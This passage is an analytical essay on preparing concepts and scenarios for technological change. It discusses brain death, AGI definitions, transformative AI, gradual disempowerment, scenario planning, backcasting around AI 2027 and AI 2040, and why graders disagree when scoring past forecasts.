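So doctors had a clear question eleven years before the Harvard report and a name for the condition nine years before it. The remaining step was to decide that the condition was death. *Brain Death* (2018), an article in the Hastings Center Report, argues that the committee proposed a concept that was useful but not coherent, and gave no reason why irreversible coma should be death itself. If that is right, the committee did not rely on a discovery made after 1959, and someone could have proposed the same rule then.

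It is much less clear that anyone could have foreseen which rule would be adopted. A thoughtful doctor in 1930 might have suggested a third status, neither alive nor dead, with its own duties. Calling the patients dead let surgeons take organs without breaking the rule against killing a donor, but this did not matter in 1930, when there were no organ transplants. People could have prepared a description of the patients and a list of possible rules, which would have saved some families years of confusion.

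A more suitable vocabulary already existed for in vitro fertilisation (IVF), which first led to a birth in 1978. In *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, Hopster, Rueda and Hillenbrink (2025) trace the concept of reproductive autonomy, which played a major role in legal debates about abortion and contraception. In the 1990s it became central to arguments about who may use IVF and genetic testing. Its early advocates were not preparing for IVF, but the concept still applied because it concerned an old question, who decides whether someone has children, and was not tied to any device. Two cases from medicine are weak evidence, but they suggest that a category is more likely to last if it is built around a lasting human concern.

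### Preparing concepts on purpose

Philosophers call the deliberate revision of concepts conceptual engineering. One example is the redefinition of "planet". Better telescopes revealed objects similar in size to Pluto in the outer solar system, and astronomers expected to find hundreds more. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union changed the definition to exclude Pluto and these other objects. It was reacting to a discovery, but also preparing a category for objects that nobody had yet seen. Hopster and Löhr note that people can adapt their concepts to disruptions they only anticipate.

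The philosopher P.F. Strawson objected to this kind of redefinition in general, arguing that it changes the subject. Hopster et al. reply that a science sometimes needs to change the subject. That is a fair answer for astronomers, but forecasters need to be more careful. If someone predicts something under one definition and people later adopt a definition that is easier to meet, the prediction has not come true just because the word now applies.

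Revising a concept also requires some idea of what people will want it for, and their moral views may change along with the technology. The Dutch philosopher Tsjalling Swierstra and his colleagues Dirk Stemerding and Marianne Boenink developed a method for exploring such changes, called techno-moral scenarios, and in 2009 applied it to an imagined pill against obesity. The writer first describes present moral views and how they came about, then introduces the technology and works out the arguments it would provoke. The writer can draw on past controversies for this, because people tend to repeat the same patterns of argument about new technologies. The last step is to consider plausible ways the dispute might end. A cheap and safe pill could change what "responsibility for one's weight" means, either by leading people to treat obesity as an ordinary illness or by leading them to blame those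 who refuse to take the pill.

In 2007 the philosopher Alfred Nordmann published an influential attack on speculative ethics about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. He objected to a slide from "if" to "then". For example, a writer supposes that brain implants might one day let people share thoughts, and a paragraph later asks what society should do about the implants. The writer has turned a remote possibility into a present problem without giving any evidence that it is likely. Nordmann added that people have limited attention for ethical questions, so imaginary problems draw attention away from real ones.

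Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that probability should not be the only guide to what deserves attention. A 2 per cent chance of harming 50 million people means an expected one million victims, while a 90 per cent chance of harming 100,000 means 90,000. Roache is right, but her argument works only when a probability is available, and Nordmann complained that speculative writers seldom give one. Armin Grunwald suggested in 2010 that speculative work can be valuable as exploration, provided that nobody mistakes it for advice on what to do now. His suggestion fits the preparation of concepts better. Working out what "owning a thought" could mean takes little effort, and it does harm only if people start writing laws as though the implants existed.

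Responsible innovation, a European approach to building social values into technology at an early stage, has replaced prediction with the question "what if?". Stone, van Grunsven and Marin (2020), in *Before Responsible Innovation*, think this only postpones the difficulty unless people also know the history of the values involved. Their example is street lamps fitted with cameras and sensors. People have argued about street lighting as a form of policing since the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, so the questions these lamps raise about surveillance are less new than they seem. Anyone who knew that history could have had the categories of "safety", "privacy" and "public order" ready for the new lamps, though a lamp that records faces may still require people to rethink what privacy in a street is.

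### Intelligence explosion

AI is a useful test case because people coined several of its main categories well before there was anything to apply them to. A category prepared in advance is most useful if people who disagree about the future could agree that it applied once they saw the evidence.

In 1965 the British mathematician I.J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The category is useful because it describes a mechanism, and it would not apply if machines took over the design work but progress did not speed up.

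Suppose some measure of AI ability takes 12 months to double, and each doubling speeds up research enough to halve the time to the next. The doublings take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and so on, so in theory infinitely many fit into 24 months. Physical limits would end this process, but most people would still call it an explosion. Now suppose good ideas become harder to find, and each doubling takes 10 per cent longer than the last. Ability would keep rising but would never explode, even if machines did all the research.

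In the harder cases between these, people are unlikely to agree that an intelligence explosion is starting, though they could probably agree later that one had happened. If each doubling of intelligence takes 10 per cent less time than the last, and the first takes 12 months, the second takes 10.8. Few people would notice the difference, yet the pattern would reach its limit within ten years. As with Danto's war, observers might be able to date the beginning only long afterwards. There is also no agreed measure of intelligence by which to tell when it has doubled.

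### AGI

"AGI" is the most widely used of these categories and the most criticised. In the 2026 essay *The term AGI is almost useless at this point*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former board member of OpenAI, compares it to a cloud, which looks like a single object from a distance and spreads out as you get closer. She thinks the term was useful when it was coined in the early 2000s, because AI systems then did one thing each, such as filtering spam or reading postcodes, and "general" clearly described something different. Today's systems are inside the cloud, beyond some definitions of AGI and well short of others.

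Toner collects a number of definitions, and people would need different evidence to apply each of them:

| AGI is a system that… | What people would have to check |
|---|---|
| outperforms people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI) | Which work counts, and in which year |
| is at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks (Google DeepMind) | Which tasks, and which people |
| has every cognitive ability that people have (Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind) | Whether any ability is missing |
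| efficiently learns skills outside its training data (François Chollet, an AI researcher) | How much practice it needs on unfamiliar tasks |
| controls itself and has its own thoughts and feelings (Pennachin and Goertzel) | Whether it has an inner life |

These differences matter because AI abilities have turned out to be uneven, far above human level in some areas and below it in others. A system can therefore meet some definitions of AGI but not others, whereas people once expected one system to meet them all at about the same time. Serious commentators announced in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026 that AGI had arrived, while others thought it was at least a decade away. Because their definitions differ, they could disagree about whether a system is AGI even if they agreed about everything it can do.

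Another problem with definitions based on the economy, as Togelius (2025) points out, is that the tasks within a job change even when its title does not. A system that can do 90 per cent of today's valuable tasks may therefore not meet the same standard next year. AI could itself cause this change. If software takes over 90 of the 100 tasks in an office, those tasks become cheap, and most of the value people add comes from the other ten and from new tasks, many of which the system would then have to do to meet the standard.

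Whether an AI system counts as AGI also depends on what help it is allowed. A commenter on a LessWrong post with the same title as Toner's essay asked when people first became able to design a Moon rocket. The usual answer is the 1960s, though people in the Stone Age had much the same brains and lacked only the right surroundings. Even today, nobody could do it alone in a room with a notepad. Someone who judges an AI model by what it could do in ideal surroundings may call it AGI decades before someone who judges it by what it can do alone.

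The term AGI still separates companies trying to build general systems from those making specialised tools, but it describes an aim and doesn't help anyone recognise success. A measurable definition would make the term easier to defend. In October 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues defined AGI as matching the range and skill of a well-educated adult. They divided this into ten abilities, drawn from psychologists' research on human intelligence, and scored models on each. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent overall and GPT-5 a little under 60, with almost nothing for storing long-term memories. People who accept the test could agree on when a system passes it. The test is less useful for judging whether clerks will keep their jobs, because a system with a poor memory might replace many of them and one with a perfect score might be too expensive to use.

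A defender could also say that AGI, like justice, is one concept with several interpretations. Hopster et al. use the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between a concept and its interpretations to explain why a concept can survive long disagreement about its details. But people constantly ask in what year AGI will arrive, which they do not usually ask about justice. Milan notes in *AGI considered harmful* that even people who have just said the term is badly defined ask this.

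An authority could settle the matter for a particular purpose, as the astronomers did for planets. In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI, because parts of their contract depended on whether it had. The panel could settle the question for the contract, but nobody else would have to accept its decision.

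Toner recommends naming the specific change a speaker has in mind. Her suggestions include fully automated AI research, AI as adaptable as people, AI that could survive without people, and AI that deserves moral consideration. These are clearer than "AGI", but some are harder to apply than others. Nobody would want to test whether AI could survive without people, and philosophers have no agreed test for moral status. She also mentions civilisation's energy output growing tenfold every year, a milestone that would be almost impossible to dispute but would come too late to be much use as a warning.

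### Transformative AI

Another approach is to define AI by its effects. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, prefer "transformative AI" because a system could change society enormously without resembling a human mind. Earlier writers had defined the term by comparison with the industrial revolution or by "radical changes" in welfare, wealth or power, without saying what would count. The two researchers therefore proposed three grades:

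1. Narrowly transformative AI causes practically irreversible change in one important area, as nuclear weapons did in war.
2. Transformative AI causes such change across most of life and society, as electricity did.
3. Radically transformative AI causes change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, with a sharp break in long-run measures of human progress such as output per person.

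A change is practically irreversible if no motivated group could undo it with the will, knowledge and resources available. This condition alone is not enough to identify a transformation of society. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone mention the QWERTY keyboard, which was patented in 1878 and is still standard, but nobody would call it a transformation of society. The grades differ mainly in the breadth and size of the change, which people can measure at least roughly.

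The grades make forecasts easier to discuss, because someone who expects AI to be like electricity and someone who expects it to be like the industrial revolution can see that they disagree, and about what. But people may not be able to tell which grade applies until long after the change. Arnold Toynbee's lectures made "the industrial revolution" a common English phrase in the 1880s, several decades after the period it usually describes. Someone living in Britain in 1790 could have seen steam engines and cotton mills but not the break in the long-run figures. The effects also depend on laws, prices and habits, so people could agree that a transformation had occurred and still dispute how much of it AI had caused.

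A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Is there actually a reason to use the term AGI/ASI anymore* thinks "transformative AI" has fallen into relative disuse because it leaves open which abilities matter. This is one person's impression, but the criticism is reasonable. A government that wants to act before a transformation has to know what kind of system would cause it, and a definition based on effects does not specify that.

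### Gradual disempowerment

The newest of these categories is "gradual disempowerment", the slow loss of human influence that Kulveit and his colleagues described in 2025. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because these systems rely on people's work, taxes and cooperation. Of the four categories, this one is most directly about social consequences, and it does not depend on any particular level of machine ability.

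It also describes a process, so it could apply before the process is complete. Haddock, following Danto, points out that someone can be writing a book even if writer's block keeps them from ever finishing it. Similarly, people could be losing their influence in 2030 even if they act in 2035 and regain it. A warning that could be true only if the disaster later happened would be much less useful.

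Observers would still find it difficult to agree that the process is under way. A fall in wages from 60 per cent of national income to 20 per cent could mean that most people have lost their bargaining power, or that they own shares in the machines and have more time for politics than ever. Observers would have to look at several indicators together, such as who owns the machines, where governments get their revenue, and how often officials overrule an AI system's recommendation.

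Influence is harder to measure than income, and AI could make it unclear what counts as influence. People normally have influence if what happens depends on what they want. If AI advisers shape what people want, events could match their wishes almost perfectly even though the advisers determine both. Observers would disagree about whether these people are powerful or managed, and more data on wages or voting would not settle the disagreement. They would first have to agree on how a person can come to want something and still count as having chosen it. Philosophers debated that question in relation to advertising, upbringing and propaganda long before AI, so they have already done some of the preparation.

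## What can scenarios and backcasting describe that forecasts cannot?

A category such as "AGI" or "gradual disempowerment" describes one kind of change. A government preparing for AI also needs to know how several changes would interact, such as whether clerks would lose their jobs before or after an international treaty, and how voters would react in between. Scenarios and backcasting are two ways to work this out.

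*Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) reviews 59 computer science papers that use scenarios. It repeats an older classification of scenarios into those that describe what will happen, what can happen, and how people can reach a specific target. A story about a nuclear war in 2031 may be a poor prediction and still be a good way to find out whether a city has enough hospital beds.

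### Several stories instead of one

The strategist Herman Kahn made scenarios a planning tool at RAND in the 1950s. No two nuclear powers had fought a nuclear war, so Kahn had no record to extrapolate. He wrote out imaginary crises step by step, asking what each side would do next and when its leaders could still pull back. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) traces the method from RAND, the French government and the American military to the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, which brought it into business in the 1970s.

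Pierre Wack, who led this work at Shell, began by separating what was already bound to happen from what was still open. He compared the first to the predictable flood that comes downstream within days of heavy rain on the upper Ganges. In the early 1970s, Shell's managers expected demand for oil to keep growing and supply to keep up. Wack's team noticed that some exporting countries would soon earn more than they could usefully spend, and so had little reason to pump more. This made a sharp price rise likely, although nobody could say exactly when it would happen. The price roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74.

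Wack thought his team's earliest scenarios had failed because they showed only that the oil price might be high or low, which managers already knew. The later scenarios described the world a high price would create and what people running refineries or tankers would have to do differently.

Planners who follow Kahn and Wack usually work through these steps:

1. Choose a decision and a period, for example whether to pay for retraining clerks over the next ten years.
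2. List what will affect the result, and separate what is fairly certain from what is not.
3. Pick the few uncertainties that matter most, and combine their possible outcomes.
4. Write a story for each combination that could really occur.
5. Test each plan against every story.

For the clerks, the main uncertainties might be how well AI does office work and how quickly employers adopt it. Retraining clerks as bookkeepers would help if AI stays unreliable at bookkeeping, but would waste money if AI becomes reliable at it. Higher unemployment pay would help somewhat in every scenario, so a government that cannot tell which scenario is most likely might prefer it.

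The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, has used a more systematic version of this method for AI. Its researchers started with 25 factors and kept nine, which they turned into yes-or-no questions. One is whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, and another is whether one developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors. The nine questions have 512 possible sets of answers. The researchers discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten types.

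Ruling out one pair of answers removes a quarter of the list, or 128 sets, so each judgement matters a lot. The researchers thought, for example, that the US and China would not race each other with huge national AI projects unless AI could already speed up AI research. This is questionable, because governments can race in response to something they only fear might happen. The US started the Manhattan Project partly out of fear of a German atomic bomb, which Germany never came close to building. The researchers also left out futures in which anyone can download powerful AI models and nobody seriously misuses them. They did this because they thought misuse mattered more for policy, not because they considered such futures unlikely. The remaining stories are therefore not a sample of what is likely.

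The list also omits any future that the questions don't cover. One of the nine questions is whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one, which leaves no clear place for a future in which the Chinese developer is ahead.

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents the results as five scenarios with two endings each. In "Plateau", progress stalls during 2026, partly for lack of good training data, and a leading company bets on one last, enormous training run. In one ending, the resulting model disappoints, AI shares collapse, and cheap, modest tools spread through everyday life. In the other, the run succeeds, and a rival soon releases a similar model for anyone to download. By December 2027, outsiders have removed its safeguards. Automated hacking overwhelms shops and local governments, and the public turns against the whole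 AI industry, hardly distinguishing companies that release their models from those that don't. Companies with closed models then make money selling protection.

A forecast of AI capability would have covered the training run and little else. The researchers left job losses and the number of AI users out of their nine questions because they saw both as results of other factors. Most of the social consequences in the stories therefore come from the writers' judgement, and the list of combinations barely constrains them. Progress did not stall in 2026, as one scenario supposed, but the other four may still be useful.

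The British Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030*, a set of five scenarios based on six uncertainties, in June 2026. The scenarios leave out any action by the British government so that officials can add a policy and work out what would change. The office expects the real future to contain elements of each scenario, so they are not mutually exclusive, and it would make no sense to give them probabilities that add up to 100 per cent.

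### One detailed best guess

Planners who write several scenarios usually avoid saying which is most likely. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) instead tried to describe what they thought would happen. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, a research group, and Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the group's material in a livelier style. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from unreliable AI assistants in mid-2025 to superhuman AI in 2027.

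AI 2027 was the product of at least two drafts. Its writers started with the period up to mid-2025 and worked forward one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped that draft and did it again. Working forward makes each period depend on the one before. If the fictional company OpenBrain has a certain number of chips at the end of 2026, it cannot train a model in January that needs ten times as many. The writers also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, a kind of war game, and on comments from more than 100 people.

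They wrote the first branch without aiming for a particular outcome, and it ended in disaster. They then wanted a more hopeful branch that started from roughly the same premises, and rewrote it several times. The hopeful branch is less of a pure forecast because they chose its general direction before writing it.

Even a best guess can be unlikely to be right. When AI 2027 was published, its writers thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later. If a forecaster gives AGI a 20 per cent chance of arriving in 2027 and a smaller chance in each later year, 2027 is the most likely year, but there is still an 80 per cent chance that AGI will not arrive then.

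### Moves that one author would miss

Someone who writes a scenario alone has to decide what every government and company does, and can easily give opponents convenient moves. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) compares tools for imagining the future of AI, from novels to expert surveys, and concludes that realistic role-play gets too little attention. In a role-play, one person acts for the American government, another for a Chinese company, and so on. Each tries to get what that party wants, and nobody controls the plot. Avin's conclusion led to *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about AI.

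If each of eight players has a 15 per cent chance of thinking of some important move, the chance that at least one of them thinks of it is 1 − 0.85^8, or about 73 per cent. A lone author of the same ability would probably miss it. The advantage shrinks if the players all come from the same few companies and universities, because they tend to miss the same things. Avin warns that role-play depends heavily on the expertise available, and that gaps in the players' knowledge can derail the conversation.

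Role-play also helps test whether a story fits people's incentives. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends asking whether the world in a story is "in equilibrium", meaning that everyone is already doing what best serves their interests, given what the others are doing. Players who pursue the goals of their roles tend to produce stories that pass this test. One reader replied that leaders often act out of ego or on a whim, so a public insult from China's leader could shift American AI policy even if neither country's interests had changed. An author who applied the equilibrium test strictly would cut that scene, but it could still happen in a war game because players can react to insults.

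People also have to play the AI systems. A player can probably find plausible moves for an AI that is about as capable as a skilled person. But a player acting as a superintelligence can only make moves that a person would think of, the same problem Vinge had when he tried to write about one.

### More detail, less probability

A story needs detail to be useful, but each added detail makes it less likely to come true as written. If a story has ten independent steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent. With 20 steps, it is about 1 per cent.

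People often judge a detailed scenario to be more likely than a broader event that includes it. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional analysts at a forecasting conference how likely it was that the US and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. The first group's average estimate was 0.14 per cent and the second's was 0.47 per cent, even though a suspension with an invasion cannot be more likely than a suspension for any reason. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine.

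The AI Futures Project acknowledges that writers, too, may overrate a future they have described in painstaking detail, because it has become easier to imagine than futures nobody has written down. Readers also cannot tell from a story how confident its writers are about each part. The group notes that it would be awkward to interrupt the plot to say that the US nationalises AGI "with 38% probability".

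The ten-step calculation gives too low a probability for a well-made story, because the story's steps are not independent. If the first step has an 80 per cent chance, and each of the other nine has a 95 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a chance of about 50 per cent (0.8 × 0.95^9), although no story can be more likely than its least likely step.

An outcome can also be likely even when each story that leads to it is unlikely. Suppose there are 20 mutually exclusive routes to an AI treaty, each with a 3 per cent chance. The treaty then has a 60 per cent chance, but a scenario that describes one of the routes will almost certainly get the route wrong.

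### Finding the gaps in a plan

Kokotajlo and colleagues call predicting the arrival of superhuman AI an "impossible task", but they think it is still worth trying because describing a complete scenario makes people notice questions and connections they had missed.

While writing its next scenario, the AI Futures Project wanted the US and China in the story to agree to a pause before either had an AI better than the best human programmers. The writers then realised that each country would need to check whether the other was keeping the agreement, and that much of the technology for doing so did not exist. Earlier in the story, they added a crash programme to develop it. The realisation also changed their view of what governments should do first in the real world.

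Discovering this gap is useful even if the scenario is unlikely, because almost any agreement between rivals who distrust each other will need a way to check compliance, whether they sign it in 2029 or 2035. A gap that appears in only one improbable scenario would deserve much less attention.

Another of the group's examples is retraining people whose jobs AI takes, which seems natural because past automation created new jobs. The group asks what would happen if AI could do all office work. Displaced workers might move into manual jobs, but there may not be enough of those jobs, and automated researchers might soon develop robots that can do them too. This conclusion depends on AI being able to do all office work. A supporter of retraining could reject that assumption, but would then have to say which work AI will be unable to do, and for how long.

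A plan that works in one plausible scenario may still be bad. The AI Futures Project compares a scenario to the blueprint and cost estimates a builder submits with a bid. A client can reasonably reject a bid that lacks them, but doesn't have to accept every bid that includes them.

### Do scenarios improve decisions?

Companies have used scenarios for about fifty years, but there is little strong evidence that scenarios improve their decisions. Shell is the best-known success, and much of that story comes from Wack himself.

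Chermack and colleagues are much more positive about scenario planning, citing research in which it led managers to adopt more flexible strategies, broadened their view of what was important, and increased trust between participants. These are mostly effects on how people think and plan, and flexible strategies do not always work better than firm ones.

They also describe research by Wade and colleagues on 24 large Australian companies that use scenarios to report on climate risk. Most gave few details of how they built the scenarios or how the results affected their strategy, and only some had clearly changed their investments, business models or risk management. Wade and colleagues conclude that many companies treat the exercise as "box-ticking".

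A case from NASA is more encouraging but harder to interpret. In 2005 the new director of the Johnson Space Center asked for a twenty-year strategy. A team from outside the centre's leadership described three futures, including one in which the centre became an "integrator" linking NASA with private companies and other countries. The leaders rejected the scenarios in 2006. Many of them thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic, but a SpaceX capsule carried NASA astronauts into orbit in 2020.

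The centre eventually adopted the integrator idea, formed partnerships with industry and created the post of chief technologist. González and Heracleous, who studied the case, think the scenarios helped start these changes. But the lead researcher had worked at NASA for more than thirty years and may not have been a neutral observer. NASA also began paying private companies to develop cargo spacecraft in 2006, so the centre might have changed without the scenarios.

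Experiments have found that scenarios can both improve and harm judgment. In 2013 Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf reported that scenario planning made management students less likely to be swayed by the way a choice was worded. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported that experts who worked through detailed scenarios tended to give the possible outcomes probabilities that added up to more than 100 per cent. Each story made its outcome seem more likely, and the experts did not lower the other probabilities enough to compensate. Someone who uses scenarios to find weaknesses in a plan should therefore be wary of also using them to estimate probabilities.

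### Working back from a desired future

The Canadian researcher John Robinson introduced the term "backcasting" in a 1982 paper on energy policy. Energy forecasters usually projected growing demand and then asked how many power stations would meet it. Robinson objected that these forecasts could be self-fulfilling, since a country that builds the power stations tends to find uses for the electricity. He proposed asking instead what kind of energy system people wanted and how they could get there.

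In 1990 he set out a general version with six steps:

1. Decide what the study is for and how far ahead it should look.
2. Turn the desired future into specific goals, limits and targets.
3. Describe the present system.
4. State which outside conditions the study will take as given, such as population growth.
5. Work out how the present system could develop into one that meets the targets.
6. Examine the social, economic and environmental effects, and revise the earlier steps if the path is unworkable or its effects are unacceptable.

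For example, a city might want to halve its car traffic by 2045 by building trams. If the lines take five years to approve and twelve years to build, the city has to apply for approval by 2028. A forecast of traffic in 2045 would not give that date.

Karl Dreborg, a Swedish researcher, wrote in 1996 that backcasting suits complex problems that small adjustments will not solve, where present trends are part of the problem and the period is long enough to leave much room for choice. Over a long period, errors in a forecast accumulate, and the outcome depends increasingly on what people decide. A forecaster who extends existing trends also treats as fixed what people may need to change. For example, projecting carbon emissions forward can show the danger but cannot describe a society that has stopped producing them. Dreborg saw backcasting mainly as a way to discover possible solutions, which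 people would then have to test by other means.

*Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-day workshop in Washington in June 2024 that tried out backcasting for AI. The 12 participants included business leaders, technologists and two former members of Congress. They read about two desirable worlds in 2045. In "Rising Choir", AI supports local production and direct democracy at every level of society. In "The Singularis", people whose abilities AI has enhanced live in harmony with unenhanced people. The participants imagined living in each world and explained how it had come about, including the key actions between 2025 and 2030 and any surprises that had helped or hindered.

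The organisers worried that AI might change society more than the participants could imagine, so they added three case studies from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. These covered machines that replaced workers, the effect of electricity and similar technologies on productivity, and the power of monopolies. The organisers hoped history would keep speculation realistic while reminding people how different the present is from the past.

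The participants discussed more flexible regulation, the danger of monopolies in AI, and international cooperation. These are sensible subjects, but a group could have chosen them without imagining 2045. The workshop did not test whether the history had helped, and Lempert and colleagues recommend that future workshops do so. They also suggest that participants write the desired futures themselves instead of receiving them from the organisers.

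### Is *AI 2040* a backcast?

On 9 July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, another long scenario, this time about what people should do. In it, the US and China agree in 2029 not to race each other to superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030. They track down nearly all AI chips and put them in data centres that both sides can inspect. Companies have to make their AI research public. In the mid-2030s, development pauses at systems about as capable as the best human experts, and people use these systems to work out how to make more powerful ones safe. Superintelligence arrives in 2040.

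The writers call this "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". They do not expect governments to adopt the plan, but they do predict what would happen if governments did. Scott Alexander, who helped write it, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America is wise "by narrative fiat" while its rivals have to behave believably. Most of the scenario is therefore a conditional forecast, of the kind Popper allowed, about what would happen if America acted wisely.

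In a backcast, the writer chooses the desired future first and then adjusts the path until it leads there. Some of the revisions to *AI 2040* worked this way. When the writers realised that the treaty would be hard to enforce, they added verification technology earlier in the story instead of letting the treaty fail. But they did not work back from a fixed picture of 2040. Alexander says the final step to superintelligence comes in 2040 only for "narrative flow", and that people should wait until 2100 if the AI systems say they need that long to be sure it is safe. So *AI 2040* is mainly a forward story about a recommended policy.

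Working forward exposed problems that a description of the desired future could have hidden. Alexander's example is unequal growth. If the American economy grew by 150 per cent a year and China's by 100 per cent, the ratio of the American economy to China's would rise about ninefold in ten years, since (2.5/2)^10 ≈ 9.3. China would have a strong reason to abandon the agreement long before then. The plan therefore restricts economic growth as well as AI research, which makes the treaty far more intrusive than it first appears.

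Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, compares the extra computing power that would accumulate under the plan to "dry tinder". The rules would keep companies from using it for the most dangerous research, but if the rules broke down, companies could switch to that research very quickly. To prevent this, the plan calls for destroying the new data centres if the deal collapses, but governments would have to do this in the middle of the crisis that had ended their cooperation. Larsen (2026) suggests in *Plan A* that a version that mainly limits computing power could address Davidson's concern.

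A reader who commented on the announcement of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* thought it had missed the possibility that the US government might take over the AI companies. The reader argued that many voters dislike these companies and that a candidate with a simple, dramatic answer could win. Someone playing an American politician in a war game might make this kind of move.

The writers put the probability of this plan or something like it at 5 to 20 per cent, according to a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). Kokotajlo also gives roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt the plan. These figures imply a chance of about 4 to 17 per cent that the world follows such a plan and avoids catastrophe. A probability this low would be a weakness in a forecast, but it matters less for a recommendation, because people can make the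 plan more likely by supporting it. They also need to know what would happen if governments adopted only half of it.

They would also need to compare it with other plans. Larsen wants people to write equally detailed scenarios for the alternatives, such as an indefinite halt to AI development, limits on each country's chips, or a single international project. He says nobody has publicly worked these out in nearly as much depth. Until someone does, *AI 2040* will look worse in one respect, because its problems are easier to see.

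### Describing a desired future in present terms

Anyone who describes a desired future has to use the concepts and values people have now, and either may change before that future arrives, as the meaning of death did after the invention of the ventilator. People who follow a backcast could therefore end up working towards a future they no longer want.

This problem is more serious for some goals than for others. A target of net-zero carbon emissions will mean much the same in 2050 as it does today, whatever people then think about nature or property. Goals for AI are less stable. "Everyone who wants a job can find one" may not matter much to people who have never needed to work, and "People stay in control" is hard to interpret if AI advisers shape what people want.

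In *AI 2040*, only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs by 2036–37, and the rest live on a public dividend. According to Astral Codex Ten, the dividend rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. The scenario describes the future in terms of jobs and incomes, but it is hard to say what an income of $1.6 million would mean when robots can make almost everything cheaply.

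Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that political factions would be "totally destroyed and rebuilt", and that new ideologies might replace many of the present ones. He did not say what the new factions would fight about. The writers can predict that political categories will change, but they do not know what the new ones will be, so they have to tell the story using present categories. Larsen says they are especially uncertain about how government and society would be organised, partly because this is further outside their expertise.

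One way to reduce the problem is to aim for a future in which people can still choose. The plan postpones the decision about which values to give superintelligence until after years of research and debate, and is meant to keep the build-up of computing power reversible. It depends less on present values than a full description of a good society would, but it still depends on them, because someone has to decide which choices are worth keeping open. Some changes are also hard to reverse. Even if governments destroyed the data centres, they could not easily restore the skills and habits of a country where hardly anyone had worked for ten years.

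Another way is to describe several desired futures and look for early steps that suit most of them, as Lempert and colleagues recommend. For example, technology for checking what a data centre is doing would help with a pause, an indefinite halt or an international project, so people who disagree about which is best could all support it. It matters who describes the futures. Barnett and colleagues quote a warning that scenarios are "always selective and political", and report that some computer scientists use them to help marginalised groups imagine technological futures of their own. This brings in a wider range of values, though they are still values that people hold today.

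In a 2003 paper, Robinson changed his view of the method and treated the desired future as something participants develop and revise during the exercise, rather than something fixed at the start. Repeating the exercise every few years would let them update their concepts and values, provided the world did not change too much in between. But even in the slowed-down world of *AI 2040*, the economy roughly doubles every year, so people who revised their plans every five years would find it about 32 times larger each time.

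## How well have past forecasts described the character of change?

Anyone who relies on a scenario, or prepares a category in advance, assumes that people can sometimes foresee what kind of change is coming. Many old forecasts have now passed their dates, so we can check that assumption. On the whole, forecasters have described devices better than social consequences. The accuracy percentages that graders report deserve caution, though, because two careful people can score the same forecast very differently.

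### Why graders disagree

*AI 2027* forecasts that AI systems will "function more like employees". A grader has to decide what would count as that before checking it, whereas a forecast of the oil price can be checked by looking up the price. Eli Lifland, who helped write the scenario, said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that a vague statement is more likely to be true, but a detailed one can be more valuable even if it is unlikely. A grader who gives vague and detailed forecasts the same mark for being right will therefore favour vague forecasters.

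In 2024 Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human within a year. *2025 in AI predictions* graded this mostly false, but called it hard to evaluate because AI is far better at some things than others. The same list includes Aidan McLau's forecast of a 60 per cent chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, and it was also graded false. In November 2026 a mathematician working with a different company's AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems. McLau was wrong about the year and the company but right about the kind of event. Unless graders decide beforehand how much credit a partly correct forecast deserves, they can easily let their opinion of the forecaster decide it.

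Hindsight can make old forecasts seem more accurate than they were. In 1972 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various outcomes of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union were. When later asked to recall their answers, people tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. A grader who knows about smartphones can similarly read too much into an old sentence about pocket telephones.

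People also remember the forecasts that came true. Suppose 1,000 people each make five independent forecasts, each with an even chance of being right. About 31 people (1,000/2^5) will get all five right by luck, and those are the forecasts that others will quote years later. David Sarnoff's music box memo is famous partly because its forecast came true.

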